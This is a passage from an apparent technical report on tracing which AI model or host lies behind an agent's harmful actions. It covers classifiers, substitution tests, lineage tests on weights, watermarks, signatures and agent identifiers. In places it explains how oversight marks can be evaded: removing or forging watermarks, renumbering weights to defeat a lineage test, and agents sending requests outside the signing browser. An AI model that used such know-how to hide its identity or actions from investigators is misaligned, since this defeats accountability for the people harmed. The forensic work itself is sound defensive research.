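An investigator rarely has examples from the exact conditions of an incident, so it matters which changes a method can tolerate.

| Study | New harness | New task | New serving software | New model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | No: F1 of 0.10–0.21, with 0.17 for guessing | Partly: 0.41–0.56 on the same site, 0.26–0.30 on another | Mostly: 0.83–0.84 | Not tested |
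| Zhao and colleagues | Not tested | New strings only: 96.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Oderinwale | Habits changed greatly in one pair | Yes: accuracy fell by 0.7 points | Not tested | Habits changed greatly within families |
| Wang and colleagues | Not tested; separate examples for each harness | Not tested | Not tested | Rejected 85–88% of runs by unlisted relatives |
| Pasquini and colleagues, writing alone | Mostly: 41% and 51%, down from 45% and 54% | Mostly: 36% and 54% | Not tested | Not tested |

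Action classifiers have the most trouble when the harness changes. Midscene.js shows the model only screenshots, while Browser Use, the second harness that Lugoloobi and colleagues tried, also supplies the page's text. The same model therefore sees different inputs and has different actions available. Training on traces from both harnesses brought F1 back to 0.74–0.81, so the difficulty comes from harnesses missing from the training data. The model's writing varies less between harnesses, but it was already a weaker signal.

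The results for new tasks seem to conflict. Oderinwale found almost no loss, and *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), which analyzed 143,209 runs, found that agents' overall profiles stayed distinctive across code repositories and programming languages. But bug fixes resemble one another, and both studies drew on many different tasks. The browser classifiers were trained on one set of tasks and tested on another. For Qwen3.5-27B, F1 was above 90% on each set of Wikipedia questions, but below 2% when the classifier had trained on the other set. Training on both sets brought the average F1 back up to 77% to 81%.

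None of these studies trained a classifier on old versions of a model and tested it on newer ones, as Ko and colleagues did for text. The large differences between generations in Oderinwale's data suggest that a classifier trained on old versions would be poor at identifying newer ones.

The safest procedure is to recreate the incident. An investigator would first identify the harness from recovered files or from clues like those in the decoy. They would then run every plausible model in that harness, on a copy of the victim's system and with a similar task. If the incident was an attack, some models may refuse the task. For this reason, Pasquini and colleagues could test few leading commercial models, and they included Claude Opus 5 only through a special access programme for security work. An investigator without such access may have no examples from the suspected model, and would then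 need its developer to run the test.

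## Testing for derivatives, copies and substituted models

A trace can match a known model family even if the family's developer neither trained nor served the model that left it. Someone may have fine-tuned the public weights, merged them with another model's weights, or compressed them to run on cheaper hardware. Another company may have trained its own model (the student) on answers from the family (the teacher), a process called distillation. A reseller may sell one model under another's name, or a host may replace the model at an address without changing the address. Who can fix a flaw depends on which of these happened.

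| What happened | Who can fix a flaw in the model |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or merging | Whoever made the derivative, and the base model's developer if the base has the flaw too |
| Compression | Whoever compressed the model, often the host, if the full version lacks the flaw |
| Distillation | The student's developer; the teacher's developer doesn't control the student's weights |
| Resale under another name | The developer of the model that really ran, not the one in the advertisement |
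| Swap behind an unchanged address | The host, by restoring the earlier model |

A derivative model can inherit some of its parent's flaws. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites research in which hostile prompts developed against a base model worked better on its fine-tuned derivatives than prompts developed against unrelated models. An investigator who finds a hostile prompt that works on a derivative should therefore also try it on the parent.

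### Comparing two sets of answers

Suppose a host claims that an endpoint, the address to which customers send their requests, serves Llama 3 8B. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated checking such a claim as a two-sample test, a standard statistical way of deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. The auditor takes three steps:

1. Put the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, several times each.
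2. Measure the distance between the two sets of answers.
3. Shuffle answers between the two sets at random and measure again, perhaps a thousand times.

If both sets come from the same model, the real distance should look like the distances from the shuffles. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one. An auditor who rejects the host's claim whenever the p-value is below 5% will wrongly reject about 5% of honest hosts.

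The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the trusted copy, z and z′ are two from the endpoint, all to the same prompt, and E is an average. The function k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got their best results by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. The MMD is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, plus the average between two from the endpoint, minus twice the average between one of each. For example, if two answers from the trusted copy agree in 10% of positions on average, two from the endpoint in 13%, and one of each in 10%, the MMD is 0.10 + 0.13 − 0.20 = 0.03. If the models were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

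With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time across several kinds of change. It detected fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected every swap between model families, but only about three-quarters of swaps between similar Llama models.

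In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 Llama endpoints at nine hosts, and 11 failed. Liang co-founded one of the hosts, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The distance between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and Meta's published weights was about 0.03, roughly the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. A failure shows that an endpoint's answers differ from the reference but not why, so it doesn't prove that the host used another model.

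The same distance can also be applied to actions. *AgentProv* (2026) puts a model in fixed situations with several tools available and compares how often it chooses each one.

### Honest hosts and partial swaps

Hosts may choose their own temperature, add a default system prompt or penalise repeated words, and any of these changes the answers. A host may also replace the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to detect such partial swaps without accusing honest hosts. It scores each answer by how surprising it is under the claimed model:

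z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

For each token t, sₜ is the surprise (the negative logarithm of the token's probability), Hₜ is its expected value under the model, and σₜ² is its variance. An unusual temperature raises or lowers the scores of all the answers, so API-TAIL first finds the temperature that brings the average score back to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares this count with the counts from the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

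On 26 honest endpoints, the highest false positive rate was 6.9%. The harder task was to detect, from 200 requests, a host that sends 10% of requests to another model. For Qwen3.8-27B under ordinary user settings, API-TAIL detected every swap to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It detected 69% of swaps to the previous Qwen version when one host served that version, and none when Qwen's own platform served it. Detection can therefore depend as much on the host's settings as on which model is substituted.

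The original MMD test did worse under these conditions. So did the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks how an endpoint's answer ranks among about 100 answers from a trusted copy. Once the researchers set the thresholds to allow for the same range of honest settings, neither test detected any of the 10% swaps in the main short-answer trials.

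Compression is also hard to detect reliably. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that a test could distinguish 4-bit weights from 16-bit ones with some models and questions but not others.

These limits matter in an investigation because one harmful action may come from a single request. If a host sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, an audit that passes the endpoint as a whole doesn't show which model handled the request behind the action. An audit weeks later is even weaker evidence, because the host may have changed the model since. The investigator should save a set of answers from the endpoint as soon as possible for comparison with later ones.

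### Resold models

Substitution seems more common among resellers that don't disclose where they get their models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three services with LLMmap, the questioning tool described earlier, and 11 of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the advertised one. The model that two of the services sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

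The researchers measured error rates on honest and dishonest endpoints they built themselves. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while the MMD test wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%. At a 3% false positive rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11. But four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller would be unlikely to save money that way, so some of these may be LLMmap errors or automatic upgrades.

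A correct match doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. The models that all three services offered as Gemini 2.5 Flash did match it, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own endpoint. The cause is unknown. An investigator who reproduces a failure through a reseller should repeat the test at the official endpoint before blaming the developer.

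BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) gives a much lower rate. In April 2026 it found signs of substitution at 10 of 171 endpoints, and repeated signs at only 2 of 149. BazaarLink is a vendor with an interest in the result. However, it tested different services and used a stricter rule, so the two counts don't necessarily conflict.

Resale can also lead an investigator to the wrong company. ChinaTalk describes "transfer stations", servers outside China that forward developers' requests to Anthropic, often for 10% of the official price. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, these services keep prices low partly by using stolen credentials and substituting other models. An operator's configuration file could therefore name Claude, and the operator could believe they were using Claude, even though the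 requests never reached Anthropic.

### Testing lineage with the weights

If investigators have a suspect model's weights, they can test whether it descends from a known model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a network's hidden units (the elements that compute its intermediate results) have no natural order, so renumbering them consistently leaves the output unchanged. Fine-tuning mostly leaves each unit's number the same, so similar units should have the same numbers in a model and its derivative. In two models that started from separate random weights, similar units would have the same numbers only by chance.

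The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the numbers agree. If the models are unrelated, any agreement is due to chance, so the test can give an exact p-value. Among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, it separated all 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. It still worked on Llemma, a maths model made by further training a Llama 2 derivative. The training after Llama 2 totalled 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2 70B.

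Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version of the test by renumbering the model's units. A second version makes two separate matchings of the same units and checks whether they agree. Renumbering doesn't affect that agreement because it changes both matchings in the same way. This version gives no exact p-value, but it still detected related models after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch. It also works between different architectures, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to initialize Llama 3.2 3B.

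Simpler comparisons of weights can become less effective after extensive fine-tuning. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that two parameter-based similarity scores dropped clearly, while its own measure stayed close to 1.

A distilled model that started from fresh random weights counts as unrelated in these tests, however closely it imitates its teacher. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tested this on small models, and its score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from distilled copies and independent models. The paper also notes that such a score shows shared ancestry but not its direction. If models A and B match, A may descend from B, B from A, or both from a third model. Establishing the direction requires release dates or training records.

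### Testing lineage from answers

An investigator who can only send prompts to the suspect model has to rely on its behaviour, and general similarity is a poor guide to whether one model was derived from another. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's next-word probabilities were closer to those of Amber, an independently trained model, than to those of CodeLlama, which was derived from Llama 2.

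*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether one model is derived from another by looking for shared mistakes. It uses 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent model answers wrongly, confidently and consistently, and to which an unrelated model rarely gives the same wrong answer. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave the parent's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen 3 model gave it to 10.

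In a test on 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. Four older methods, including LLMmap, detected 7% to 19%. Most of that gap came from a mismatch in prompt format between parent and suspect. When every model received plain text, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%. Even a 1% false positive rate is a problem in a wide search. If an investigator tests 1,000 models and ten are descendants, Stemma would flag about nine of the descendants and about ten unrelated models. Someone who knows the source of the questions could also train a model to answer them differently. The Stemma paper warns against using the score as the only basis for an accusation.

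Stemma counts distilled models as related, but the tests on weights don't, so two accurate tests can disagree about the same model. If a model's answers match a parent's but its weights don't, distillation is a good explanation to test next.

A developer with full training records has a stronger method. Models remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a suspect model assigns higher probability to examples that came later in the developer's training order. That order was random, so an unrelated model's probabilities would not depend on it. The test gave a p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged.

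The researchers also tried to identify a derivative from its text alone, by retraining copies of the parent on reshuffled data and comparing how well each predicts the text. With tiny models, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. But the method failed even with 32,000 tokens after the parent was fine-tuned on as little as 1% of the amount of data used to train it. A short message from a heavily modified derivative is therefore unlikely to reveal its parent this way.

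### Naming the teacher of a distilled model

Distilled agents also behave like their teachers, as Oderinwale's comparison of coding agents showed. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a method meant to identify the teacher from the student's text, even after further training. SCOUT replaces words with their parts of speech, so that "the model writes code" becomes article, noun, verb, noun. It counts sequences of three to five parts of speech and compares the student's patterns with each candidate teacher's. It also adjusts for candidates that resemble all models, and can return no answer if the two closest candidates are nearly tied.

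SCOUT identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for all 12 tested models that other groups had developed from R1's distilled students, whether it used maths or conversation prompts. A rival method that needs the student's weights from before distillation also got all 12 right with maths prompts, but at most 4 with conversation prompts. All 12 models came from two students of one teacher, which limits how far the result generalizes.

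Investigators need many answers from a model for this kind of test. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study of distillation, found that single answers barely distinguished 50 distilled models from 50 independent ones, while combining the evidence from a whole test set separated the two groups perfectly. The study used comparison models trained in the same way as the suspect models, which an outsider may be unable to produce.

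### Fingerprints planted before release

A developer can prepare for these disputes by training a secret response into a model before publishing it. For example, a nonsense phrase known only to the developer might always produce the same unusual word. If a suspect model responds to the phrase with that word, it probably descends from the developer's model.

Later training can erase the response. *KinGuard* (2026) fine-tuned marked models on three public datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. The fingerprint from one older scheme, Chain&Hash, disappeared completely, and the one from another, IF-SFT, became unreliable. Merging the marked model with a maths model quickly erased both. KinGuard's own fingerprint survived every kind of merge tested, with a success rate near 100%. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its fingerprints survived fine-tuning on two datasets, and that they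 also survived compression.

The inventors tested their own methods, and the fine-tuning was light. A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning on 52,000 examples might not survive training as heavy as Cursor's on top of Kimi K2.5, so failing to find one is weak evidence that a model is unrelated. Finding one is much stronger evidence that the model is related, provided the developer can prove that it chose the secret before the dispute and that unrelated models don't give the same response.

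Distillation copies no weights, so a mark can survive only if the student learns it from the teacher's text. *TextSeal* (2026) found that three text watermarks passed to students this way. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) had a similar result, although its test wrongly flagged students trained on unmarked text slightly more often than the intended 1% of the time.

### Tracing a dangerous capability

Suppose investigators recover an unnamed open-weight model that builds working exploits, along with the harness that ran it. A test on the weights links the model to a public base model released a year earlier. The ability to build exploits could have come from the base model, the fine-tuning data or the harness.

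The first experiment is the model-or-harness test described earlier, with the base model as the alternative. Imagine these success rates on 100 exploit-building tasks:

| | Recovered harness | Plain harness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 9% |
| Recovered model | 48% | 41% |

Changing the harness changes the score by 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 tasks. Changing the model changes it by 32 to 36 points, so the later training matters far more. If both models had scored about 48% in the recovered harness and about 10% in the plain one, the harness would be the likely source. If all four scores had been close to 48%, the base model would have had the capability from the start.

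The table doesn't show that the fine-tuning data taught the model anything new, because the base model may be able to build exploits but refuse, as the commercial models did in the BOSSAI case. Investigators should count refusals separately from failed attempts, then test a copy of the base model with its refusals removed. If that copy scores about 45%, the base model already had the capability and fine-tuning only reduced refusals, but if it still scores about 12%, fine-tuning probably added the capability.

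To test the data, investigators can fine-tune two fresh copies of the base model, one on the full dataset and one on the same dataset without its exploit examples. If only the first copy improves, those examples caused the improvement. Even if the dataset is secret, its style may point to the teacher model that generated its answers. A method like SCOUT could show that the answers came from a stronger commercial model, whose developer could then look for the account that collected them.

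Derivatives often have derivatives of their own, so the recovered model may be several steps from the base. Investigators should run the exploit tasks on every public model in the chain and look for the step where the score jumps. To find the chain, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* uses the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, an increase that the model's descendants should partly inherit. If the recovered model assigns unusually high probability to an intermediate model's training examples, it probably descends from that model and not directly from the base. Merging complicates the search, because the skill may have come from a second parent. Zhu and colleagues' layer-by-layer test can show which parts of the recovered model the base doesn't account for.

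If the capability came from the base model, its developer should warn users and change the next version, though the developer can't recall copies people already have. Every other derivative also needs testing. If the capability came from the fine-tuning data, the people to contact are the company that fine-tuned the model and whoever distributes the dataset, and other derivatives of the same base may be harmless. If it came from the harness, withdrawing the model would achieve little, because an operator could swap in another.

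## Using watermarks, signed records and agent identifiers

The tests on text, actions and weights can work even when nobody prepared for an investigation. A developer, host or operator can also mark an agent's output in advance, for example with a hidden pattern in its text or a signature on its web requests. Checking such a mark can be quicker and more certain than training a classifier, but only if the evidence contains the mark and the investigator can reach someone who can read it.

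### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that is simple enough to work through by hand. It adds three steps each time the model chooses a token:

1. The software turns the previous token into a number by a fixed rule, which can include a secret key, and uses that number to start a random number generator.
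2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green list", which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a "red list", which holds the rest.
3. The software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

Anyone who has the key can rebuild the lists from the text alone, without running the model. In text from any other source, a share of about γ will be green by chance. The test measures how far the count exceeds that:

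z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

G is the number of green tokens among T tokens. The numerator is how many more green tokens there are than expected without a watermark, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count in unmarked text.

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked message of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6.12. If a message that long contains 90, z is 40/6.12, or about 6.5, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in a billion unmarked messages. A message of 20 tokens with 9 green ones has the same green share, 45%, but z is only 4/1.94, or about 2.1. About one unmarked message in 25 of that length would contain at least 9 green tokens.

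Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a text as watermarked when z is above 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. At a green share of 45%, a text needs about 75 tokens to reach that threshold. In a test with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, they detected 98.4% of 200-token texts from a small model. The texts they missed were mostly predictable, such as passages the model had memorised.

### Why tool calls carry little signal

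The watermark works only where the model has several plausible next tokens. With δ = 2, the software multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. If many next tokens are equally likely, the green share rises from 25% to about 71%. But if the format of a tool call makes a closing bracket 99.9% probable, the model will still produce the bracket 99.3% of the time, even if it is red and every alternative is green.

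Tool calls consist largely of such tokens, including field names, punctuation and file paths copied from earlier output. Suppose an agent's commands total 200 tokens, and the format and task determine 160 of them. About 40 of those 160 will be green by chance. If 18 of the 40 tokens not determined this way (45%) are also green, the total is 58 and z is only 1.3. At that rate, the agent would need to produce nearly 1,900 tokens to reach a z of 4.

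Repetition makes the problem worse. A pair of tokens has the same colour every time it appears, so running one command 50 times provides little more evidence than running it once. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once, which prevents false positives but leaves fewer tokens to test.

Investigators should therefore look for the agent's prose, such as emails, notes and code comments, and test several messages together. If ten 20-token messages each contain 9 green tokens, each is weak evidence alone, but together they contain 90 green tokens out of 200, which gives a z-score of 6.5. The combined score is valid only if all ten messages came from the same source and the investigator didn't select them for their high scores.

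### Who marks text and who can check it

Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a key and the preceding few words, rather than ordinary random numbers, determine the choice between suitable words. The mark is sparser in code and factual passages than in other text, although code comments can carry it.

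As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks. The marks apply worldwide in the chat product, Claude Code and the programming interface (API), and to Claude models served by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if an operator changes the temperature or a similar setting.

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. API customers anywhere can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. An attacker who builds an agent on OpenAI's API can therefore leave the watermark off, whereas one who uses Claude would have to remove Claude's watermark.

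Each provider keeps its own key and decides who may use its detector. Anthropic offers access to eligible regulators, law enforcement agencies, journalists and independent researchers, among others. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. A company that has just been attacked may therefore need the police or an approved researcher to run the detector for it.

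A positive result usually identifies only the developer. OpenAI's detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, without naming the user or showing the prompt. Anthropic's key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude had a part in the text. Neither company says its mark reveals the model version. Anthropic's mark is also present when Amazon or Google serves Claude, so it doesn't identify the host.

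The investigator also has to know which detector to try. If five companies' detectors each have a 1% false positive rate, running all five on an unmarked text gives almost a 5% chance of at least one false match. The EU's Code of Practice on marking AI content, as quoted by the news media standards body IPTC, provides for a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

### Editing, open weights and forgery

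The length of a passage strongly affects whether a detector finds the watermark. In OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. The detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics. Rijo reports a detection rate of 17% after 25% of the words had changed.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' calculations look more encouraging because they assume a longer text with a stronger mark. Their example has 1,000 tokens, all green, with γ = 0.5. An attacker who knows the lists and changes 200 tokens in the most damaging way can turn 400 red, but the remaining 600 green tokens still give a z of 6.3. Far fewer changes would hide a weaker mark in a short email, and an operator who has another model rewrite everything will probably remove the mark completely.

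Open-weight models are a bigger gap. The software that picks the tokens adds watermarks like these, so anyone who downloads a model can run it with software that leaves them out. The modified local models in the BOSSAI attacks would probably have carried no watermark, whatever their original developers did. Fingerprints planted in the weights can survive a download, but testing for them usually requires access to the model.

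Marks can also be misleading. A European Commission (2026) study of text marking includes the difficulty of learning and forging a mark in its definition of reliability. An attacker might collect enough marked text to imitate the pattern, but it is easier to ask Claude to write a ransom note and have an agent based on another model send it. The detector would correctly find Claude's mark in the note, but an investigator who blamed Claude for the intrusion would be wrong. A mark that appears throughout an agent's notes and code comments is much better evidence of which model ran the agent than a mark in a single message.

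*Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) compared current methods with the AI Act's requirements that marks be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, and found that none met all four.

### Testing without the key

An investigator without access to a detector might try to find out whether a live model uses a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026) tried this on Claude in *Watermark Claims Under Test*. The published test asks a model to repeat a phrase containing a number and then choose one of four words, such as names of fruits. If a keyed watermark is active, the preferred fruit should change with the digits just before it.

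The test found no watermark on Claude Fable 5.1 in any of ten set-ups, although Anthropic says it watermarks the model. Experiments on an open Qwen model suggested one possible reason. SynthID-Text leaves out the mark when the preceding tokens repeat an earlier sequence. If the software includes the prompt when checking for repeats, repeating a number from the prompt turns off the mark where the test looks for it.

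In a redesigned test with 40-digit numbers, Fable's choices shifted by up to 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. The shifts for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked were 7 and 12 points. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, which broke the rules set before the test. An unmarked Qwen model also showed a shift of 59 points. Desyatirikov therefore called the result inconclusive. Anthropic later marked the other two Claude models, and one of them then showed a shift as large as Fable's without any refusals, which favours the watermark as the explanation. Even a clear result would show only that the model marks its text, and an investigator would still need the key to test a particular message.

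### Signed web requests

A user-agent string is easy to copy, a problem that cryptographic signatures are meant to solve. Under a standard called HTTP Message Signatures, the company behind an agent creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Its software uses the private key to sign selected parts of each request, such as the website's name and the time, and puts the signature in a header. The website can then check the signature with the public key.

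A valid signature on a request from ChatGPT Agent shows that someone with OpenAI's private key signed parts of the request. Unless someone has stolen the key, this is strong evidence of which product sent the request and which company runs it. The signature doesn't identify the user or the model checkpoint, and it doesn't cover unsigned parts of the request, which could include the text the agent submitted.

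Investigators can check a signature months later if the website saved the signed parts of the request and the signature headers. They should also save the public key on the day of the incident, because the company may replace it. A signature is much less likely to help if an agent breaks out of its normal browser and sends requests from a command line, because those requests may bypass the software that signs them.

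### Signed output records

Files can carry signed records too. Under the C2PA standard, the software that makes a file attaches a signed record containing a hash of the content. If someone changes the content, the hash no longer matches. Anthropic attaches these records to supported file types, such as PNG and JPEG, and anyone can check them with a free tool. OpenAI puts both a C2PA record and an invisible SynthID watermark in supported images, so that one may remain if the other is lost.

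A screenshot or a change of format can remove the record. A valid record shows that the company's software processed the file, but the software may only have converted a drawing made by a person.

Most of an agent's output is plain text, which doesn't come with such a record. A host could sign a receipt for every response, giving the time, the exact checkpoint, and hashes of the prompt and answer. A receipt among an operator's recovered files would be much harder to fake than an ordinary transcript. The EU's Code instead treats logging as a complementary measure for text, according to the law firm PLMJ. The provider keeps the logs, so an investigator has to ask for them.

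### Proving which weights ran

A signature from a host proves who answered, and the host could still have used a different model from the one it named. Attestation can provide evidence about the weights themselves. It uses a chip whose manufacturer has given it a private key that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The process has four steps:

1. The chip hashes the software that starts on the machine.
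2. That software hashes the model's weights as it loads them and adds the result to the record.
3. The chip signs the record, together with a random number from the person checking it, so that the host can't reuse an old record.
4. The checker compares the hashes with those of known software and known weights.

The attestation record shows what the machine had loaded, but not that a particular answer came from that machine. A host could attest one machine and answer from another. To link answers to the attested machine, its software can create a signing key pair, include the public key in the record and sign every answer with the private key.

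The checker also needs a reference hash, which anyone can compute if the weights are open. The developer of a closed model could register the hash with an auditor and keep the weights secret. Attestation also depends on the chip's security, which matters because the host may have physical access to the machine and a reason to cheat.

| Record | Who signs it | What a valid signature shows | What can stay unknown |
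|---|---|---|---|
| Web request | The company that runs the agent | The request came from that company's product | Model, operator and any unsigned content |
| File record | The company whose software processed the file | The file hasn't changed since signing | Who created the content, and often the model version |
| Receipt for a response | The host | The host stands by its statement about the model | Whether the statement is true |
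| Attestation | The chip | The machine loaded particular software and weights | Who rented the machine, and which answers came from it unless the software signs them |

### Identifiers for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and Kolt (2024) proposed giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session with Claude 3. They compare this to aircraft registration numbers, which identify a particular Boeing 747 and lead to information about others of the same type. They think identifiers are most useful when a system can have a large effect on the world, for example by moving money or contacting people.

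*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could help people respond to an incident and act against the agent causing harm, much as an operating system uses a process number to stop one program. If an agent places thousands of false orders with a shop, the shop could send the agent's identifier to the host, which could end that session without shutting down other customers' agents.

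A field for the model and version would also help trace faults that affect many operators. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a hash of the weights as a "partial identifier" because every agent started from the same release shares it. This makes the hash poor for finding one operator but useful for tracing a shared fault. Suppose agents at three unrelated companies delete customer records in the same week. If the fields show the same checkpoint in three different harnesses, the developer should look for a fault in the model. If the checkpoints differ but the harness is the same, the harness is the better place to start. The identifier should therefore include the harness version too.

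The field should identify the underlying model and its exact checkpoint. A product name like "Composer 2" would not have revealed the underlying model, Kimi K2.5, and a label like "latest" can refer to a different checkpoint every month. An agent that uses several models, like the CARLIY0S system, needs a separate value for each action. The host should fill in and sign the field, because an operator could write anything in it.

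### What laws and standards require

Current rules require much less than this. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect that they are artificial, but the mark doesn't have to name a model or version. The Code of Practice, which sets out ways to comply, is voluntary, according to the European Commission. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. The Australian Computer Society says the duty to make text detectable has an exception for "very short text". Many of an agent's messages may be that short.

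A separate EU duty to tell readers that text is AI-generated is also narrow. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that it generally covers only published text that informs the public on certain topics, and does not apply when a person has properly reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for it.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, comes closer to what an investigator needs. As passed in 2024, it requires large providers to include their name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier in generated images, video and audio, where feasible. It doesn't cover text, and the system version may not identify the exact checkpoint. HTTP Message Signatures doesn't require a model name because it is meant to show who signed a request.

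### The costs of naming the model

The main security objection is that attackers can use the same information. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that a website owner who knows which model is visiting can choose from known attacks on that model, or search for a new one more efficiently. This could help attackers a lot, since some models in the hijacking competition described earlier were much easier to attack than others.

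A public field naming the model would identify it to a hostile website on the first request, before the agent had read the page. Attackers can often work out the model from the agent's behaviour, so secrecy protects less than it seems to, but this usually takes a fairly long visit. The field would add little risk for a product whose model is already public, and more for a company's private agent.

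Operators also have commercial reasons to keep their model secret. Competitors who know the model can work out which supplier a company uses and roughly what it pays. Customers and regulators may have good reasons to want that information, but a company could reasonably object to giving it to every website its agent visits.

For users, the greater danger is tracking. If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, websites can combine their records of its visits to profile the person it works for. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users.

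A host could give each agent a new identifier for every session or website and keep a private list of which identifiers belong to the same agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a local identifier, which works within one domain, and a global one, which works across the internet. But with changing identifiers, two victims would need the host's help to discover that the same agent had attacked them both.

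Sealed fields could protect the model's name in a similar way. The host would encrypt the model's name and version so that only a designated investigator could read them, then sign the result. A website could check the signature and store the field without being able to read it, then send it to the investigator after an incident. The host would have to add fresh random data each time. Otherwise, agents running the same version of a model would all carry the same encrypted text, and websites could use it to group them. Dividing the decryption key between two organisations would make it harder for either to misuse it.

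If the model field is sealed, nobody outside can notice a false entry until the investigator opens it, and perhaps not even then. Attestation would make lying harder. Governments would also have to agree on who holds the keys when the host, the operator and the victim are in different countries. Restricted watermark detectors already work somewhat like sealed fields, since the mark is in public text but only approved people can read it. Given the risks, a sealed model field seems better than a public one for most agents, with a public signature from the host so that victims know whom to contact.

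### When there is no mark

The more often a suspected source marks its text, the more a missing mark counts against that source. Suppose one in ten of OpenAI's API customers has turned on textGrain, and the detector finds 80% of marked passages with a 1% false positive rate. It would find nothing in about 91% of passages written by agents using OpenAI's API, compared with 99% of unmarked passages from elsewhere. A negative result would reduce the odds that the text came from OpenAI's API by only about 8%.

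If a developer marked everything and its detector worked equally well, a negative result on an unedited passage of the same length would cut the odds that the developer's model wrote it by 80%. If editing lowered the detection rate to 17%, a negative result would cut those odds by only 16%. Before concluding anything from a missing mark, an investigator needs to check whether the suspected product was marking its output on that date, in that region and with those settings. For instance, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face almost three months before OpenAI launched textGrain.

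## Matching the evidence against the provider's records

An investigator can use a host's logs to identify a model that left no watermark or signature, often down to the checkpoint. The investigator has to work out which company to ask, send it something it can search for, and judge an answer that few outsiders can check.

### What a provider can search

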